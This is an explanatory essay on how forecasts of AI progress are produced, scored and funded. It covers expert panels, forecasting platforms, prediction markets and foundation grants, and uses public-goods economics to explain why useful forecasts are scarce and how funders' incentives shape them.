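# Funding forecasts of AI's future as a public good, and how funders' agendas can distort them

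## What AI forecasts are, who makes them and who pays

An AI forecast is a stated, checkable expectation about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, or what effects and risks they will bring. It is usually a probability or a range. The claim that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030 counts as a forecast if someone has settled in advance which study will be used to measure the hours. "AI will transform office work" is too vague to count, because people could keep arguing about whether it had come true.

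Officials consult such forecasts when they draft rules, companies and investors use them to decide what to build or buy, and researchers use them to choose which dangers to work on. The forecasters include professors who fill in monthly surveys, hobbyists on public websites, traders, research institutes and AI systems. Most readers pay nothing for the forecasts. Much of the funding comes from charitable foundations, and some comes from rich individuals, AI companies, governments and investment firms.

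### One question from wording to resolution

A forecast usually goes through five steps. Someone words the question, someone chooses the forecasters, each forecaster gives a probability, and an organiser combines the probabilities. In the fifth step, the organiser publishes the result and later resolves the question, which means deciding how it turned out by rules fixed in advance. A mathematics question illustrates each step. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025.

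In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) set the test for this in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The answer is Yes only if Clay credibly reports a solution, found either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. A majority of five mathematicians from the relevant field must then agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to exist without the AI.

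For the second step, the organisers invited computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, found through citation counts, conference papers and employers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered this round between August and September 2025, along with 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public. Those who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline it. In LEAP's first round, 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invited and 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the results did not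 change meaningfully. This is some reassurance, but weights can only correct for traits that the organisers recorded. If the lab employees who took part think differently from those who declined, reweighting will not reveal it.

Each expert then gave a probability for each date and wrote a rationale for these numbers. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each. Some experts with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One sceptic cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. Many sceptics also cited Clay's rule that at least two years must pass between publication and prize, which they thought made 2027 almost impossible.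 But the question was whether a solution would be reported, and its wording did not mention the award of a prize. So at least some of the low forecasts probably reflect how experts read the rules more than what they believe about AI.

In the fourth step the institute took the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size. It was 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter of them said 30% or less, and another quarter said 81% or more. Other formulas give different results. If five experts answered 10%, 30%, 60%, 81% and 95%, which are roughly the actual answers at five points along LEAP's range for 2040, their median would be 60% and their mean about 55%. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many ways of combining probabilities on three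 datasets. Most of them did better than the plain mean or the median, though most also performed similarly to one another.

The institute published the results on 10 November 2025. Events then moved faster than the median expert had expected. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

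Even after an event happens, people have to decide whether it resolves the forecasting question. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) addressed the Riemann announcement in early December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that computer checking alone does not meet its prize rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance. On a plain reading, LEAP's question could resolve to Yes long before Clay pays anyone. Someone still has to decide whether a given statement from Clay is a credible report that a solution exists, and the five mathematicians still have to vote.

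### Scoring a probability

Once a question has resolved, an organiser can grade the forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts with a naive rule, in which the score equals the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. This rule rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 if she reports 90%, and 0.70 if she claims to be certain that it will happen.

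A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. The best known is the Brier score: the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better, "like in golf", as GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* puts it. The same forecaster now faces these expected penalties:

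- reporting 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- reporting 90%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Exaggeration costs her 0.04. In general, if she believes *q* and reports *p*, her expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She can do nothing about the first term, which reflects her own uncertainty. The second is the price of misreporting, and it vanishes only when *p* equals *q*. (Some platforms add up the squared errors for both Yes and No, which doubles every number and changes no ranking.)

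If LEAP's question resolves to Yes by the end of 2027, an expert who said 10% for that date will take a penalty of 0.81, and one who said 50% will take 0.25. The larger penalty would not show that 10% was unreasonable, because events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten. It takes many resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. LEAP ties some of its prizes to proper scoring rules, but a forecast for a date in 2040 can't be scored this way until the date arrives or the event happens.

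### The main kinds of forecast

LEAP is an expert panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it possible to track how their forecasts change. This is harder with one-off surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the median date for human-level AI in such surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in one published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. Because the respondents were different each time, it is hard to know how many people changed their minds. In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 that it had first asked nine months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast rose in both groups,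 and by about twice as much among superforecasters.

The panel's own future opinion, rather than an outside fact, will settle some of its questions. In the same round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work). The median year, if that happens, was 2050. This forecast can be checked, but in a weaker sense than one about a proof or a sales figure.

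Open platforms drop the second step almost entirely, since anyone may join. Metaculus, a leading one, publishes a community prediction, which is the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Only its staff resolve questions, and under its guidelines, question writers should expect rejection if resolving a question would take staff more than about 15 minutes, unless the question is important enough. Much also depends on how a question is worded. isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) had a community prediction of 38% in November 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires that the AI work alone and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. In June 2026, its median date was December 2035. A mathematician who works with Claude and releases the result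 as computer code would meet neither condition. Some questions also attract few forecasters, and only 17 people had answered the stricter question, compared with 230 for isinlor's.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 31 cents, one can read the price as a probability of about 31%. A trader who believes the chance is 45% expects to gain 14 cents by buying, and such purchases push the price up. The price therefore combines traders' opinions. On Manifold, which uses play money, the contract *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket run markets with real money.

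Many of these forecasts draw on trend data. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, tracks AI models, chips and supercomputers, and tests models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. *What is Epoch?* (2025) describes the organisation's aim as giving outsiders a clear view of a technology that few people see up close. Epoch's data is used both to make forecasts and to judge them. LEAP panelists received its figures as a baseline when they forecast scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch built, and their forecasts will be checked against Epoch's later reports.

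A scenario tells a connected story about the future instead of answering one question. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, released in April 2025. Vollmer writes in *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team* that it drew on trend extrapolation, spreadsheets, industry rumours, talks with experts and tabletop exercises in which players act as presidents or chief executives. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". A scenario can show how developments in technology, business and politics might affect one another, which a list of separate probabilities does badly, but it is much harder to score than those probabilities. The team wanted to add an ending with longer timelines to make clear that it was not confident of general AI by 2027 or soon after.

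AI systems also make forecasts, and researchers compare these with people's forecasts on the same questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such tests. One, ForecastBench, used 200 questions, gave each human participant a random 20, and compared the pooled human answers with the models' answers. The other, at Metaculus, compared AI systems with each other on about 300 questions, then compared a combination of the best ones with roughly ten expert forecasters on about 100. How to interpret such results is disputed. LEAP asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the published summary had lost the nuance of the full report.

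### Public goods and the sources of money

To economists, a public good is both non-rival and non-excludable. Non-rival means that one person can use it without leaving less for others, which is true of a weather report but not a sandwich. Non-excludable means that its maker cannot easily stop people who have not paid from using it. LEAP's published medians fit this definition well, because a minister and a student can read the same 20%, and once a newspaper has printed it there is no practical way to charge them. A private briefing for a bank is also non-rival, but the forecaster can withhold it from anyone who does not pay.

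One project can produce both private and public results. When the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned work on computing trends, Epoch AI gave the agency a short private report and published the underlying data.

The table below draws on Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of its donors and clients up to October 2026, on Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, and on Vollmer's appeal for the AI 2027 team. Open Philanthropy, a large US foundation, is now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch's list gives amounts for most donations but none for Epoch's client work.

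| Kind of payer | Payer → recipient | Date | Sum and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Coefficient Giving → Epoch AI | October 2026 | $22,732,096, general support |
| Foundation | Coefficient Giving → Epoch AI | March 2026 | $2,740,000, public tracker of data centres |
| Foundation | Survival and Flourishing Fund → Epoch AI | October 2026 | $451,000, general support |
| Foundation | Open Philanthropy → Metaculus | April 2024 | $2,750,000, forecasting platform |
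| Foundation | Open Philanthropy → Metaculus | April 2023 | $3,000,000, forecasting platform |
| Individual | Jaan Tallinn → Epoch AI | January 2025 | $600,000, general support |
| Individual | Chris Prichard → AI Futures Project | 2025 | $15,000, the AI 2027 team's work |
| AI company | OpenAI → Epoch AI | 2024–25 | Development of FrontierMath |
| AI company | Google DeepMind → Epoch AI | 2026 | Test of an AI mathematician on FrontierMath |
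| Government | EU AI Office → Epoch AI | 2026 | Technical consultations |
| Investor | Bridgewater AIA Labs → Epoch AI | 2025–26 | Consultations |
| Investor | Sequoia Capital Global Equities → Epoch AI | 2025 | Research on trends in AI training |
| Traders | Customers → Kalshi | Continuing | Trading fees, which vary with volume |

Small donors seem mostly to supplement large funders. The AI 2027 team said it needed between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to continue through 2026, and its public appeal raised $35,600. One donor, Austin Chen, expected large funders to fund the team amply but gave $5,000 anyway, partly because he thought it useful for the team to have more than one source of money.

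By that standard the field is not in a strong position. Epoch AI lists donations with stated amounts totalling about $50 million since June 2022, of which Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, or some 96%. The list leaves out donations below $70,000, and Epoch also earns client fees. Metaculus received $11.25 million from the same foundation in three platform grants, the two in the table and an earlier one of $5.5 million. The foundation hoped to get better forecasts for its own use in areas where it makes grants, including AI. In February 2024 it made forecasting an official area of its grantmaking, as Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program*, but it has since closed the dedicated fund. It also funded LEAP, together with the donor Craig Falls. A reader who compares LEAP's experts with the Metaculus crowd and checks both against Epoch's data is therefore consulting three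 organisations that have shared one main source of grants.

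## Why too few useful forecasts are made without public or charitable money

Readers of AI forecasts could in principle pay for them, which would make the field less dependent on one foundation. Economists have a standard theory of why users of a public good rarely pay for it. The theory explains much about AI forecasts but not everything, because traders sometimes pay well for forecasts that are of little use to anyone else.

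### How many studies a group of users should want

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the usual condition in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), a mathematical treatment of ideas that he traced back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. A café should make another sandwich if one customer values it at more than it costs to make. A public good serves all its users at once, so what matters is how much they would gain between them from one more unit. Supply should grow until that total has fallen to the cost of the unit:

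sum of all users' marginal benefits = marginal cost

Here "marginal" means "from one more unit".

In an invented example, 100 organisations read public studies of AI's future, each study costs $50,000, and each organisation values *x* studies at $20,000 × √*x*. One study is worth $20,000 to each organisation and four are worth $40,000, so each additional study adds less value. When *x* studies already exist, one more adds about $10,000/√*x* for each organisation, or $1,000,000/√*x* for all 100. This combined gain equals the $50,000 cost of a study when √*x* is 20, so the best number of studies is 400. Together they cost $20 million and are worth $40 million to the 100 organisations.

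If each organisation buys studies for its own purposes and everyone can read the results, a buyer counts only its own gain. It stops where $10,000/√*x* equals $50,000, which gives *x* = 0.04. Once somebody has paid for 4% of a study, nobody has a reason to pay for more, so in practice no studies are made. The first study would cost its buyer $50,000 and bring it only $20,000, although the study would be worth $2 million to the group. The gap widens with more readers. With 200 organisations, the best number of studies rises to 1,600, while the voluntary number stays at 0.04.

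An agreement to split the cost would be fragile. At 400 studies, each organisation pays $200,000 and gets research worth $400,000 to it. If one drops out, the rest can still afford 396 studies. The one that left saves $200,000 and loses research worth about $2,000 to it. Using a good that others paid for while contributing nothing is called free riding.

People free ride less than this arithmetic implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes a common experiment in which, for example, ten students get €10 each and secretly choose how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but players typically contribute 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. Contributions fall when the game is repeated, probably because some players give only as long as they think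 others are giving. People also contribute outside the laboratory because they enjoy giving or think it unfair not to, as with the hobbyists who forecast on Metaculus without pay. Still, the AI 2027 team's public appeal raised less than 2% of the smallest sum the team said it needed. Some small donors may have been free riding, fairly reasonably, because they expected a foundation to step in.

A producer can also tie the public good to something it can sell. In the eighteenth century, nobody could charge a passing ship for the light from a lighthouse, but British ports could charge the ships that docked, and these dues often paid for the lights. Epoch AI similarly uses profits from consulting to subsidise its public data. This method pays for public work only while there are clients who want private work.

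The figure of 400 studies depends on knowing what each organisation would gain, which a real funder doesn't know. Asking them won't settle it, because organisations that expect to share the bill have a reason to understate how much they value the research, while those that expect a foundation to pay have a reason to overstate it. The theory gives good reason to think that voluntary purchases fall short, but a foundation can't use it to work out how large its grant should be.

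### The trouble with selling a forecast

This argument assumes that non-payers can read the studies. If a seller could shut them out, each organisation in the example would pay up to $400,000 for a subscription to all 400 studies, and the seller could cover its costs by charging $200,000. Some private research is sold this way. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why selling information is usually harder than this.

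Forecasts are hard to sell partly because, as Arrow wrote of a piece of information, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he need not pay for it. Suppose a consultant offers a labour ministry a forecast of when AI will take over most bookkeeping. The ministry can't tell whether the forecast is worth the fee until the consultant names the year, but once he does, it already has what it wanted.

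Forecasts are harder for buyers to judge than most inventions. An engineer can often tell from a new design whether it will work, but a ministry could read a whole forecast and still not know for ten years whether it was any good. Arrow noted that buyers may rely on the average value of similar information in the past. This favors forecasters with a long record, and hardly anyone has one on questions such as what AI will be like in 2040.

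A second difficulty is that any buyer can copy the information after the sale at little or no cost. Arrow doubted that any law could fully prevent this, since using information tends to reveal it. A forecaster may be able to protect the text of a report, but probably not a forecast in it, such as "20% by 2030".

Even a seller who overcomes both difficulties creates waste. Serving one more reader costs almost nothing, so any price above zero excludes somebody who would have benefited. In the example, every organisation values the studies equally, but real users differ, and a subscription priced for a bank will be too expensive for most students, reporters and town councils.

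Arrow expected the shortage to be worst for basic research, which is valuable mainly for the later research that other people do with it. Much of the data behind AI forecasts is valuable for the same reason. Few people have a direct use for a count of the world's AI chips, but forecasters need one to project computing power. Arrow concluded that the best use of resources would require funding from the government or another body that does not judge research by profit and loss. He added that such a body would have trouble deciding how much to spend and ensuring that researchers used the money well.

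### Betting instead of selling

A forecaster who can't sell a forecast may be able to bet on it. Someone who expects AI companies to buy more chips than investors think can buy shares in a chipmaker. Those purchases push the price up, and everyone can see the price for free. If this worked perfectly, trading profits would pay for the research, and public prices would reflect its results.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed why market prices can't reflect all available information when research costs money. In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is unforeseeable, and traders can learn the other part by paying for research. Traders who don't pay try to infer the researchers' findings from the price. A price that fully revealed the findings couldn't last, because nobody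 would pay for research if looking at the price would do just as well. A market without research couldn't last either, because the price would contain no findings and the first trader to pay for some could make a profit.

Markets escape the contradiction because prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with research. In the model these are random changes in the supply of the asset. Other traders then can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage, and the researchers earn enough from this confusion to cover their costs. For the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solved in full, the closeness of the link between the price and the researchers' findings (the squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1) is:

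1 − (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*

Here *c* is the cost of research, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the uncertainty that research can remove divided by the uncertainty that remains. If *a* and *n* are both 1, the figure is 0.78 when research costs 0.1 and 0.18 when it costs 0.3. Above a cost of roughly 0.35, nobody does any research. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from a free price when the research is cheap but very little when it is expensive, as a careful study of how AI will change employment over ten years probably would be.

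### When traders do too much research

The theory so far predicts too little forecasting, but Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that private rewards can also produce too much. He distinguished discovery, which finds something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is early news of something everyone will eventually see. Most AI forecasts are foreknowledge. A forecast about 2030, for example, predicts what everyone will be able to look up by 2031.

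In Hirshleifer's example, each person will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and people can trade claims on the harvest in advance. If one person secretly learns that conditions will be good, he can sell his claims on corn in a bad year, which he knows are worthless, and use the money to raise his consumption from 200 units to 333. The extra corn comes from the other people. If everyone had heard the news at once, the prices of the claims would have changed and each person would have ended up with 200 units. The community should therefore spend nothing on the forecast, because it gains nothing overall even though one person could gain a lot.

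The result changes once people can use the forecast to decide what to produce. In Hirshleifer's next example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow either 25 extra units for a good year or 24 for a bad one. If a forecast of a good year is public, everyone plants for the good year and the community has more to eat. If only one person knows the forecast, he does better by planting for the bad year, even though he knows it will not come. At the old prices, he can sell the 24 bad-year units in advance for 12, but the 25 good-year units for only 7.5.

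This matters for AI because some forecasts are useful mainly to traders. A fund that learns on Monday what an AI company will announce on Friday can make a large profit at the expense of whoever sells to it, but four days' notice is of almost no use to anyone else. Investors therefore have reason to spend heavily on predicting product launches and quarterly chip sales, perhaps more than the predictions are worth to society. A public forecast of which occupations will shrink by 2035 is more like the planting decision, since students and employers can change course if they hear it in time.

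Hirshleifer wrote that in a world with production, private spending on information may or may not be excessive. He also noted that a trader who has already placed her bet wants the news to spread, because she profits when others learn what she knows. Some trading research becomes public for this reason, but a trader has no such motive to publish findings that count against her position. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that proposals for financial markets range from subsidies for gathering information to taxes on speculative trading, and that economists have barely worked out which would leave people better off.

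### What commercial prediction markets publish

Prediction markets are the nearest thing to a direct test of whether useful forecasts get made without public or charitable money, because trading produces probabilities that anyone can see for free. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covered about 194,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026. Sport made up roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, while sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up over 80% on Polymarket. The author judged 6,797 of the contracts, or 3.5%, to be potentially useful to someone other than the people betting.

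Some of these are clearly worth having. The analysis counted 2,821 contracts on risks such as military strikes and bank failures, with $3.8 billion traded, and listed energy traders and shipping companies as beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war. Another 196 contracts gave what the author considered new and accurate information about tariffs. No charity had to pay for any of this, so some useful public forecasts do get made without charitable money.

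Prediction markets have done less well on AI. The analysis found dozens of AI contracts, with $25 million traded, mostly on which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi runs one on the best AI of the week and settles it by Arena, a website where users vote on models. Its author could not imagine a company choosing a supplier, or an official choosing a regulation, learning much from these contracts. His business sells AI-made forecasts, so he has a reason to be hard on competitors. But a one-week contract is plainly of little help to someone planning a data centre or choosing a degree.

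Traders favor exciting topics, and public need does not reliably attract them. Kalshi opened in 2021 with contracts on weekly Covid cases and vaccination, the sort that academics had asked for. The average contract drew only $8,000 in trades. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, the price of one contract implied a 3% chance of more than 35,000 cases in Germany, and cases did exceed that number. According to the Asterisk analysis, no hospital system or disease agency seems to have used the prices.

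That last detail suggests that the shortage may also exist because institutions make little use of forecasts. Metaculus, where the author used to be chief technology officer, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years, but he thinks they have had minimal effect on institutions. If officials would ignore better forecasts, the benefits in Samuelson's sum are smaller than forecasters tend to think, and some grants will have paid for forecasts that nobody used.

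The essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* describes a more useful set of contracts, which would cover employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. Official US statistics, which cover about 830 occupations, would settle them. A school-leaver could consult the prices before choosing a course. According to the essay, such markets hardly exist, mainly because few firms have yet wanted to insure themselves against AI's effects on the labour market and because traders earn too little for tying up their money. It asks AI companies and donors to subsidise trading until the markets can sustain themselves. A Metaculus employee replied that his platform already runs a tournament on AI and jobs with a $35,000 prize pool, but this too depends on money from someone other than the forecasters.

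### Ten years in a contract

Suppose a market offers a contract on whether the number of US bookkeepers will halve within ten years. A "No" contract costs $0.90 and pays $1 if the number does not halve. A well-informed trader is 95% sure that it won't, so she expects to get back $0.95 for each $0.90, a return of about 5.6% over ten years, or roughly half a percent a year. Savings at 4% a year would return 48% over the same period, so she has no reason to trade even though she has better information than the market.

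Buying "No" would earn her at least as much as her savings account only if it cost 64 cents or less. A trader who shares her view that "Yes" has a 5% chance would pay no more than about three cents for it. If the price of "Yes" is between 3 and 36 cents, people who know the right figure is 5% therefore won't trade. A newspaper could report a 30% chance for years because nobody would find it worthwhile to correct the price.

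The same pattern appears in real prices. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably accurate shortly before a contract expired but significantly biased for events further off. Their model predicts that prices will overstate the chance of unlikely events and understate the chance of likely ones, and their data confirmed it. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) isolates the cost of waiting by looking at contracts whose outcome is almost certain but which have not yet paid out. Such a contract should cost very nearly $1, and most of any discount compensates buyers for having their money tied up.

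An obvious remedy is to pay interest on open positions, and the platforms have begun to do so. Kalshi offered 3.50% in March 2026, and Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only on certain contracts. If the price stayed near $0.90, the trader in the example could expect about 47% over ten years at Kalshi's rate, instead of 5.6%. That is almost as much as her savings account would earn, and at 4% she would earn more than the account.

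This weakens the standard argument considerably, but part of it still holds. Both rates are variable, so nobody can count on them for a decade, and Polymarket pays its reward out of its own treasury. The trader also takes a 5% risk of losing her whole stake to earn slightly more than savings would pay, or even less. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), theory predicts that without interest, long contracts will have larger errors, less trading and wider gaps between buying and selling prices than short ones.

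Interest lost on money tied up in long contracts can't be the only problem, either. Manifold uses play money, which couldn't earn interest in a bank, yet *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* finds that, a few days after opening, a market due to resolve in a year gives essentially no information beyond the base rate (how often such questions resolve to Yes in general). Distant events are harder to predict. Still, extra money seems to help most on long contracts, which traders have the least reason to hold. In the Asterisk analysis, contracts with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but there was no significant link among shorter ones.

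### Other forecasts that remain scarce

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a particular event occurs or a policy is adopted. Officials would like to know, for instance, how many serious AI accidents to expect with and without a licensing law. A prediction market can offer a contract on accidents that refunds traders if the law does not pass. But if the law has a 10% chance of passing, a trader who expects to gain five cents per contract if it passes can expect only half a cent overall, and her money is tied up either way.

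A conditional market's answer may also mislead. Parliament might pass a licensing law because of a frightening accident, and the market would then forecast more accidents with licensing than without it, even if licensing prevents some. A contract on whether the law had caused a fall in accidents would be impossible to settle, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Metaculus has tried conditional questions without a market, but according to the Asterisk analysis, users have not taken them up and forecasters find them technically awkward.

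Prediction markets and tournaments offer little reward for accurate forecasts of unlikely disasters. Suppose the market gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and a trader has good evidence that the true figure is 0.1%. She can buy "No" for 99 cents and expect to gain less than one cent. In a tournament, if the catastrophe does not happen, the Brier penalty is 0.0001 for a forecaster who said 1% and 0.000001 for one who said 0.1%, which is too small a difference to base a prize on. But the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a lot to a government. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion at 1% and $1 billion at 0.1%. Betting on human extinction makes no sense, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

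Rationales are scarce for a different reason, which is that a trader who explains her reasoning before she has finished buying loses profit to others who act on it. Market prices come without rationales, but readers often need them to know what a number means. For example, the LEAP sceptics had Clay's two-year prize rule in mind, which their numbers alone didn't show. LEAP gets rationales by paying people to write them.

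Cheaper research would reduce the shortage. In the invented example, if AI forecasters cut the cost of a study from $50,000 to $500, a single organisation would buy 400 studies for its own use, the number that was best for the whole group at the old cost. The Asterisk author thinks chatbots are already starting to make research cheaper, because they will attempt a forecast on any subject, explain it and answer follow-up questions. He expects many people to prefer Claude's forecasts to Polymarket's prices even where the forecasts are less accurate. Lower costs would still leave part of the shortage, because a chatbot's forecast for 2040 is no easier to check today than a professor's, and both need data that somebody has to collect.

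### What AI companies keep to themselves

AI companies hold some of the most useful evidence about AI's future, including how their unreleased models perform and what they plan to train next. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, argues that by default a few people close to the technology will hold most of the information about it, while officials, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. Such secrecy is unsurprising given Arrow's analysis, because a company that can't sell information without losing control of it may do best to keep it for its own use.

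Outsiders have to interpret hints. Some LEAP experts, for example, cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind about the Millennium Prize problems. The remark could have reflected inside knowledge or salesmanship, and most of the panel had no way to find out which.

Grants can fund outside measurement like Epoch's, but they can't make a company disclose what it wants to keep private. Even when a company gives outsiders access, the public may not benefit. In 2025 Epoch was considering whether to test models for AI companies before release, and worried that non-disclosure agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. Part of the shortage of good AI forecasts therefore comes from secrecy, which more grants will not fix.

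Individual researchers may also keep their reasoning private. Some of the people with the most detailed ideas about how AI could reach human level want to build it first, and others fear that publishing their ideas would make it arrive sooner. This is probably less of an obstacle than it was a few years ago, because more people now follow the subject and many capable analysts have no stake in the outcome.

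### Could better public forecasts do harm?

Some funders share forecasters' fear that forecasts might speed up AI. On Manifund, a website where donors explain their grants, one supporter who made a small donation to Epoch worried that good public data could convince more people that AI is a big deal and lead them to join a race to build it. The donor also worried that the data could add to the pressure by showing companies or countries in the race that they are falling behind.

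The donor had three replies. First, most people who matter already believe that AI is important, so there is little left to reveal. Second, good data can calm the leader of a race as well as alarm the others, as the "missile gap" of the Cold War suggests. Many Americans in the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, when in fact the United States was ahead, and accurate public figures would have weakened the case for a build-up. Third, the leading AI companies know far more than outsiders do, so they learn little from public forecasts. The donor concluded that the danger was probably not large but did not claim to be confident.

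These replies answer some versions of the worry better than others. Another chart of rising AI investment seems unlikely to start a race in 2026. A detailed argument that one particular obstacle is about to fall might, because a reader can accept that AI is important and still not know where to put the next billion dollars. The third reply covers the leading companies but not governments or investors, who know less and could also speed up the race. The missile example shows that accurate information can calm a race, but it doesn't show that this is the usual result, and data showing that the leader's advantage is small may frighten everyone.

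Hirshleifer identified a separate harm from public forecasts, which can stop people from insuring each other against a loss. Suppose a bookkeeper and a translator both expect AI to wipe out one of their two occupations, but neither knows which. They might agree to share their future earnings, which would reduce the risk for both. If a reliable public forecast names bookkeeping before they sign, the translator no longer has a reason to agree. Hirshleifer showed that cautious people would pay to keep such news from coming out before they had made their arrangements, if they had no other use for it. But a bookkeeper who hears early enough can use the news to retrain, and the forecast may be worth more to her than the lost insurance.

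Samuelson's condition can include harms like these as part of a study's cost. If every study in the invented example did $50,000 of damage on top of its $50,000 price, the best number of studies would fall from 400 to 100, which is still far more than the buyers would pay for on their own. So a moderate risk of harm is a reason to fund fewer forecasts and choose them carefully, not to leave the field to the market. Choosing is difficult because the detailed rationales that readers most lack are also the most likely to help someone build AI faster.

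Epoch's policy is to stay neutral on whether faster AI progress would be good for society, a question that divides its staff. It will take on work that may speed AI up or slow it down, as long as the main purpose is to improve public understanding. A foundation that sees an AI race as the biggest danger could reasonably refuse to pay for some of that work.

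## How different ways of paying shape what forecasters do

A foundation with $100,000 to spend on forecasts can give it to an organisation it trusts, offer it as a prize, or let traders win it in a market. Forecasters will do different work in each case. Money from customers also shapes their work, so two equally honest and capable forecasters will choose different questions if one is funded by trading fees and the other by grants.

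### What each source of income rewards

An exchange that charges fees on trades earns more when people trade more, so it has reason to offer contracts that settle quickly and let customers bet again. On one Polymarket contract, customers bet on whether the price of Bitcoin will go up or down in the next five minutes. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, counted 738,393 trades in it over about 24 hours, worth $10.38 million. All the AI contracts in the Asterisk analysis drew $25 million in total, mostly over more than two years. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* also describes a $1 million programme that ran through August and paid traders for keeping offers open, only on contracts on cryptocurrency prices that lasted between five minutes and four hours.

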